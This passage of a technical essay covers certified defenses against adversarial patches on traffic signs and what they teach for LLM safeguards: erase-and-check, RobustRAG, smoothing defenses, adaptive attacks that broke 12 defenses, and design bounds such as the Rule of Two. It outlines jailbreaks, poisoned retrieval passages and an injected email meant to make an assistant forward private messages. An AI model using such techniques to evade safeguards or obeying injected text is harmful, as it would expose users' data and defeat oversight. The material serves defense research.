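Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers in their stop sign attack, and other attackers could do the same. Detecting k patches requires correct labels under every combination of k masks, and recovering from them requires correct labels under every combination of 2k masks. The table shows how many masked predictions are needed to certify one image with 36 masks, and how long they take at 16.7 milliseconds each.

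| Patches | Detection | Time | Recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.6 seconds | 666 | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 666 | 11 seconds | 66,711 | 19 minutes |
| 3 | 7,806 | 2 minutes | 2,391,495 | 11 hours |

A recovery system can often finish sooner in operation, but a detector has to make all of its predictions before it can accept an image without an alert. Two minutes per image is far too slow for a car.

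Splitting a patch in two also makes images harder to certify. *PatchCleanser* certified recovery for 63.2% of 500 photographs against one patch covering 2% of the image, but for only 45.8% of the same photographs against two patches of 1% each.

In the extreme case, the attacker changes single pixels scattered over the image, and masking no longer works. Chiang and colleagues adapted their interval method to this attacker and certified 86.8% of MNIST digits against any 10 changed pixels, but only 25.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

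### Changes outside the patch

The proof compares the attacked image with a clean one that is identical outside the patch. Two photographs of a real sign are never identical, even when taken a second apart. The clean image must therefore be the hypothetical photograph that the camera would have taken at the same moment without the sticker.

Camera noise, rain and the shadow of a tree would appear in both photographs, so they don't break the proof. But they make the clean photograph less likely to be certified, because networks make more mistakes on poor images. Kumar and Agarwal's test with scattered extreme pixels, described earlier, shows how severe this can be. Certified accuracy measured on clear photographs could be much higher than a camera would achieve at night.

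The proof no longer holds if the sticker changes pixels beyond its own edge. A glossy sticker can reflect light onto the sign it is stuck to, and blur smears the sticker's border. JPEG compression works on blocks of at least 8 by 8 pixels, so changing one pixel can alter its neighbors. Enlarging a crop also blends adjacent pixels. Defenders can allow for these local effects by adding a margin to the assumed patch, so that a margin of 7 pixels on each side, for instance, turns a bound of 32 pixels into one of 46. A margin doesn't help with automatic exposure, because a bright sticker can darken the entire photograph.

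Some attackers don't use stickers. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) lists attacks on traffic signs that use projectors, lasers, neon light, reflected light and shadows. The proof covers a small spot of laser light just as it covers a sticker, but a shadow across half the sign would exceed every bound in the first table.

### Attacks on production cars

Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial vehicles, in which 28 of 30 combinations failed, are the best evidence of how published attacks work outside the laboratory. The team reproduced three methods of hiding signs: Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 and the later SIB and FTE. They designed each sticker against one of two public object detectors, then drove toward the signs at 5 miles an hour on a sunny parking roof.

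RP2 and SIB each worked in one of ten combinations. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but neither hid a speed limit sign from it. FTE never worked, although its designers had reported the highest success rate on unfamiliar systems, 89.8%, and had fooled a commercial car.

Wang and colleagues tested the cars' memory for signs, one reason for the failures, by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory, so a hiding attack on them would have to work throughout the approach. If it had an independent 90% chance of working on each of ten stretches, it would work on all ten only about 35% of the time.

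However, memory can't explain the pattern across cars, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that was fooled had it. The more likely reason is that the team had to design the stickers for other networks.

Memory also helps attackers who want a car to see a sign that isn't there, because they only have to fool it once. With a 10% chance on each of the ten stretches, they would succeed about 65% of the time. These attackers typically print a poster of a whole sign, which would fill a tight crop. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the low success rate they found doesn't apply to posters.

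The study didn't test the patch bound, but it suggests that the standard threat model is unrealistic in assuming that attackers know the network completely. The model may also underestimate how large their patches can be.

### Physical tests of certified defenses

Published tests of certified defenses against printed patches are hard to find. Saxena and colleagues used only digital patches on traffic signs and left physical stickers for future work. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested printed decals on model vehicles. It notes that most patch defenses are built for such bounded regions, but it did not evaluate any of those defenses.

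Empirical defenses have better physical evidence. Zheng and colleagues photographed their 30 printed patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 meters, from many angles and at five light levels. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defenses. But these patches weren't designed to evade the defenses, and the results don't show whether a certificate's assumptions would hold.

*REAP* (Hingun and Sitawarin, 2022) offers a compromise between digital and physical tests. It places digital patches on more than 14,000 signs in real street photographs and adjusts them for each sign's angle and lighting. This could test the assumptions about size and shape, but it can't test whether a real sticker affects the pixels around it, because the patches are digital.

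To check whether a real sticker fits the assumed bound, somebody would have to photograph a sign from a fixed camera with and without the sticker and see which pixels change. The test should also include harmless stickers, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses a black screen and random noise for this purpose, and criticizes earlier physical tests for often reporting only isolated successes.

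### A specification or a convenience?

The bound can serve as an engineering specification, like the weight limit on a bridge. Operators can use it to determine what the system can withstand, and it remains useful even if a patch exceeds it. Attackers also have a reason to keep patches small, because people may notice and remove large ones. Human drivers also can't read a sign when a sticker covers most of it.

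A bound on patch size should be based on the size of sticker that somebody could put on a real object. Zhou and colleagues instead used 32-pixel patches on ImageNet because earlier papers had, and *PatchCleanser* also took its patch sizes from earlier work. Even an attacker's need to avoid notice doesn't guarantee a small patch, because adversarial clothing covers most of a person without looking like an attack.

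The usual 2% bound therefore looks more like a research convention than a specification. An operator who needs a specification has to work out the largest plausible patch for a particular camera and crop, then build masks to cover it. For the 20 cm sticker, the masks must cover a square about 60 pixels wide if the sticker is upright, or 84 if the attacker can rotate it. Even at 64 pixels, PatchCleanser could certify fewer than half of the ImageNet photographs.

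## What can safeguards without a bounded attacker learn from patch detection?

A sticker has a limited size, even if the defender guesses it wrong. Many attacks on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have no such limit. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces harmful content its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page, email or other document that the model will read while working for someone else. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a jailbreak defense, assumes that the attacker can submit any text.

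The masking proofs don't depend on the input being an image. They need four things:

- a list of places where the attack could be, which is short enough to check and certain to include the right one
- a way to remove the contents of each place, so that for the right place, nothing the attacker wrote remains
- a model that still gives the right answer on what is left
- a rule for disagreements that works however the attacker influences the other answers

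Language-model safeguards can meet these conditions in a few settings, mainly when the attacker can add only a limited amount of text or control only a limited number of documents.

### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) considered jailbreaks that add text to a harmful request. They measured the added text in tokens, which for an LLM are words or parts of words.

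In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of the prompt. The erase-and-check defense runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It raises an alert if the filter flags any of these versions.

To see why this works, let P be a harmful request and α the attacker's addition, with a length of at most d tokens. One of the versions is missing exactly the tokens in α, so it is identical to P. If the filter flags P, erase-and-check therefore flags P + α. Over any set of harmful requests,

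detection rate of erase-and-check on P + α ≥ detection rate of the filter on P.

As with masking, the proof holds for any α within the bound, and the defender can calculate the guarantee without running an attack. The certified detection rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests with Llama 2, a general-purpose LLM, as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for this task. A test of 120 requests can't rule out a miss rate of about 2%.

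Unlike certified accuracy against patches, these rates don't fall as the bound grows. A patch replaces part of the image, so the defender has to recognize the object from what remains. Here the attacker only adds text, so erasing the right tokens restores the whole request. As with patches, though, the certified rate doesn't measure false alarms.

A safe prompt gets through only if the filter accepts it and every shortened version of it, but erasing words can change the meaning. For example, erasing words from the end of "How do I steal the show at my sister's wedding?" eventually leaves "How do I steal". Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts, much as patch researchers trained classifiers on occluded images.

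They also covered attackers who insert one block of text anywhere in the prompt and attackers who scatter single tokens throughout it, which they call infusion. The table shows the DistilBERT results for a prompt of n tokens.

| Attack | Growth in versions to check | Largest d tested | Safe prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | d | 30 | over 98% | – |
| Insertion | n × d | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 seconds |
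| Infusion | nᵈ | 6 | 99.2% | 28 seconds |

Llama 2 accepted 97% of safe prompts when the attack was limited to a suffix of 20 tokens. Its accuracy fell faster with insertions, because each extra version of the prompt to check is another chance for a mistake. The insertion tests stopped at 12 tokens.

Real prompts would be much harder to handle. The safe prompts in these tests averaged about 14 tokens, so most ran out of tokens to erase well before the 30-token limit. Checking a 500-token prompt for insertions of up to 20 tokens requires checking 9,810 versions, which would take around 30 seconds at the roughly 3 milliseconds per version that these tests imply. If the insertion were six scattered tokens, there would be about 21 trillion ways to choose which tokens to erase from that prompt.

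The false alarm rates are probably too optimistic as well. The safe prompts were about subjects such as solar energy and Halloween traditions, while the harmful ones were requests for help with bombs or fraud. Real users also ask many questions that fall in between.

Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a majority rule, which raises an alert only if the filter flags most of the versions. The majority rule can certify additions of at most d/2 tokens, because many versions still contain part of the attacker's text. Erase-and-check needs only one flag because it only has to prevent harmful prompts from passing as safe. The researchers argue that users have no reason to make their own safe prompts look harmful. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but someone who wanted to disrupt a system that reads documents could plant text to trigger alerts.

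A faster variant checks a random 30% of the versions. It detected over 90% of attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds, but it has no certificate, because it may skip the version that matches the original request. The attack in that test also targeted only the filter.

The main limitation of erase-and-check is that it needs the harmful request to remain intact. If the attacker rewords the request, no erasure restores the original, and the defense works only if the filter recognizes the new wording. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request itself for future work.

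### RobustRAG

An attacker's text is easier to isolate when a system reads several separate documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds passages relevant to a question, and an LLM uses them to write an answer. An attacker can publish a page hoping that the search engine will return it.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker controls at most k′ of the k retrieved passages but can write anything in them. Its defense, RobustRAG, has the LLM answer the question separately from each passage, so the attacker can affect at most k′ answers.

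For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG returns the most common answer. Adding k′ malicious passages pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked ones, so the certificate counts only the votes from the other k − k′. If n₁ is the number of votes for the leading answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up, the result is safe when

n₁ − n₂ > k′.

If one of ten passages is malicious, it can shrink a 6–3 lead among the other nine only to 6–4. Levine and Feizi's strip voting uses the same idea, with strips in place of passages.

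Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the LLM to answer the question again using only these keywords. With ten answers and the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least two. A single malicious passage can't add "Fuji" to the list if no other answer contains it, and can't remove "Everest" if at least two other answers contain it.

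If a keyword appears in exactly one clean answer, the attacker can still decide whether it is kept by choosing whether to add a second mention. The certification procedure checks every combination of these keywords and certifies the question only if the final answer is correct each time. If there are more than 15 such keywords, the procedure stops and counts the question as uncertified.

The table shows results for Llama 2 when one of ten passages is malicious. The first three rows give accuracy. For biographies, another LLM rated the text from 0 to 100.

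| Task | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 21% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG had little effect on clean accuracy in question answering, but the certified share was about half as high for short-answer questions as for multiple-choice questions. Each set had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

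Two published attacks reduced ordinary RAG's short-answer accuracy on RealtimeQA to 1% and 9%. RobustRAG scored 64% against both. Its accuracy against the best possible attack with one malicious passage must be between 64% and the certified 34%.

RobustRAG could certify nothing when half the passages were malicious. Xiang and colleagues point out that useful clean passages have to outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person relying on the passages couldn't know which to believe. A single malicious page can therefore break this condition for an obscure question with only one useful source.

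Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, criticize RobustRAG for losing information when it combines answers and for struggling with complex tasks. Like RobustRAG, their system gets a separate answer from each document, but it then uses a language model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents, and gives the whole set to the LLM.

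They prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the chance of selecting any malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. However, the proof assumes that the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes, even on answers based on the attacker's text. This guarantee is therefore weaker than a patch certificate, which assumes nothing about how a network handles the attacker's content.

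The assumption may also be too strict for clean documents. With eight clean documents out of ten, it allows the detector to report false contradictions in fewer than 6.25% of clean pairs, and this limit falls as the number of documents rises. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was wrong on about 9% of a standard test, although only some of those errors would have been false contradictions.

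Newer work still depends on a bound. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another provable defense, uses eight retrieved texts by default and poisons one of them (20%, rounded down).

### When the attacker writes the whole input

If a user can write any prompt, the attack can span all of it. Only removing the entire prompt is certain to remove the attack, and that leaves nothing to check. Splitting the prompt into pieces doesn't help, because the attacker wrote all of them. Unlike a patched image, a harmful request in unusual words may have been harmful from the start, with no clean version to recover.

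Some researchers make assumptions about how attacks behave instead of limiting what the attacker can write. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually, and proposed assuming only that the attack fails with a certain probability.

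The new assumption is more realistic, but its numbers come from measurements of existing attacks. A future attacker could look for prompts that survive more changes. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyzes this family of defenses theoretically. The value of any such guarantee depends on whether it covers every possible prompt or only those that behave as the analysis assumes.

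Most language-model safeguards have no certificate, and their record resembles that of the early patch detectors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defense. None of the defenses was robust, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

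The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power, so the study shows that these defenses can fail but doesn't measure how often they fail against ordinary users. Nasr and colleagues also note that automated attacks are less reliable on LLMs than on image classifiers, and that skilled people often do better. Automated attacks alone are therefore a weaker test of an LLM defense than of an image defense.

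Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some LLMs, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof hides a request in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The LLM has time to solve the puzzle and uncover the request, but the filter doesn't.

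This is compatible with the guarantee for erase-and-check, which holds only if the filter can recognize the request once the added text is gone. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Their theorem shows that there are models no fast prompt filter can protect, but not that today's models are among them. The proof therefore doesn't establish, for any particular model in use, their broader conclusion that filters outside the model can't make it safe.

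### Can a system's design create a bound?

Developers can limit where an attacker's text goes and what it can affect, even though they can't limit what the attacker writes. This matters most for agents, which are LLMs that use tools, for example to send emails or edit files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all LLMs. It recommends that an agent running without human supervision have at most two of three abilities in any session: to process untrusted inputs, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to change things or communicate externally. In its example, an attacker tries to trick an email assistant into forwarding the user's private messages. The developer could let the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or require human approval before it writes to anyone new.

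Only the restriction on senders resembles a patch bound, because it limits where an attack can enter. The other two limit the damage an attack can do if it takes over the agent. That can be more useful than detection, since it doesn't require anyone to recognize the attack.

Privilege separation can offer a guarantee closer to the masking proof. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes designs in which one agent chooses the actions and a separate, quarantined agent handles untrusted data. If no data flows from the quarantined agent to the one in charge, the chosen action is

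a = g(u),

where u is the user's request. The untrusted document isn't an input to g, so its contents can't change the action, whatever their length or wording. For the same reason, a patch can't change a prediction made with the patch fully masked.

The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so a summary of a malicious web page could still be false. The strict version also rules out many useful tasks. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the amount and the account number have to come from the invoice. Once the system lets those details through, whoever wrote the invoice can influence the payment.

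Such limits are also hard to enforce. A trusted sender may forward a malicious message or lose control of an account. Meta says that users may approve actions without reading the warning, and that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as background tasks that approval requests would disrupt. Bounds on retrieved passages have a similar weakness, because they rely on search engines to keep most malicious pages out. Shen and colleagues treat a page's rank as evidence of reliability, but Xiang and colleagues don't, because attackers can manipulate rankings.

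StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the LLM to follow only the instructions. This training doesn't enforce the boundary, because the model still reads both channels and has to ignore any instructions in the data. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes the approach as conceptually strong but notes that it requires a modified interface and retraining, which may be difficult for developers who use another company's closed model. StruQ was one of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested.

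Jailbreaks are harder to bound by design because the attacker is also the user the system is supposed to serve. A developer can restrict the model's tools or the topics it covers, but an open-ended chatbot has to accept whatever the user writes. Meta's rule is not meant to prevent an agent from helping an attacker.
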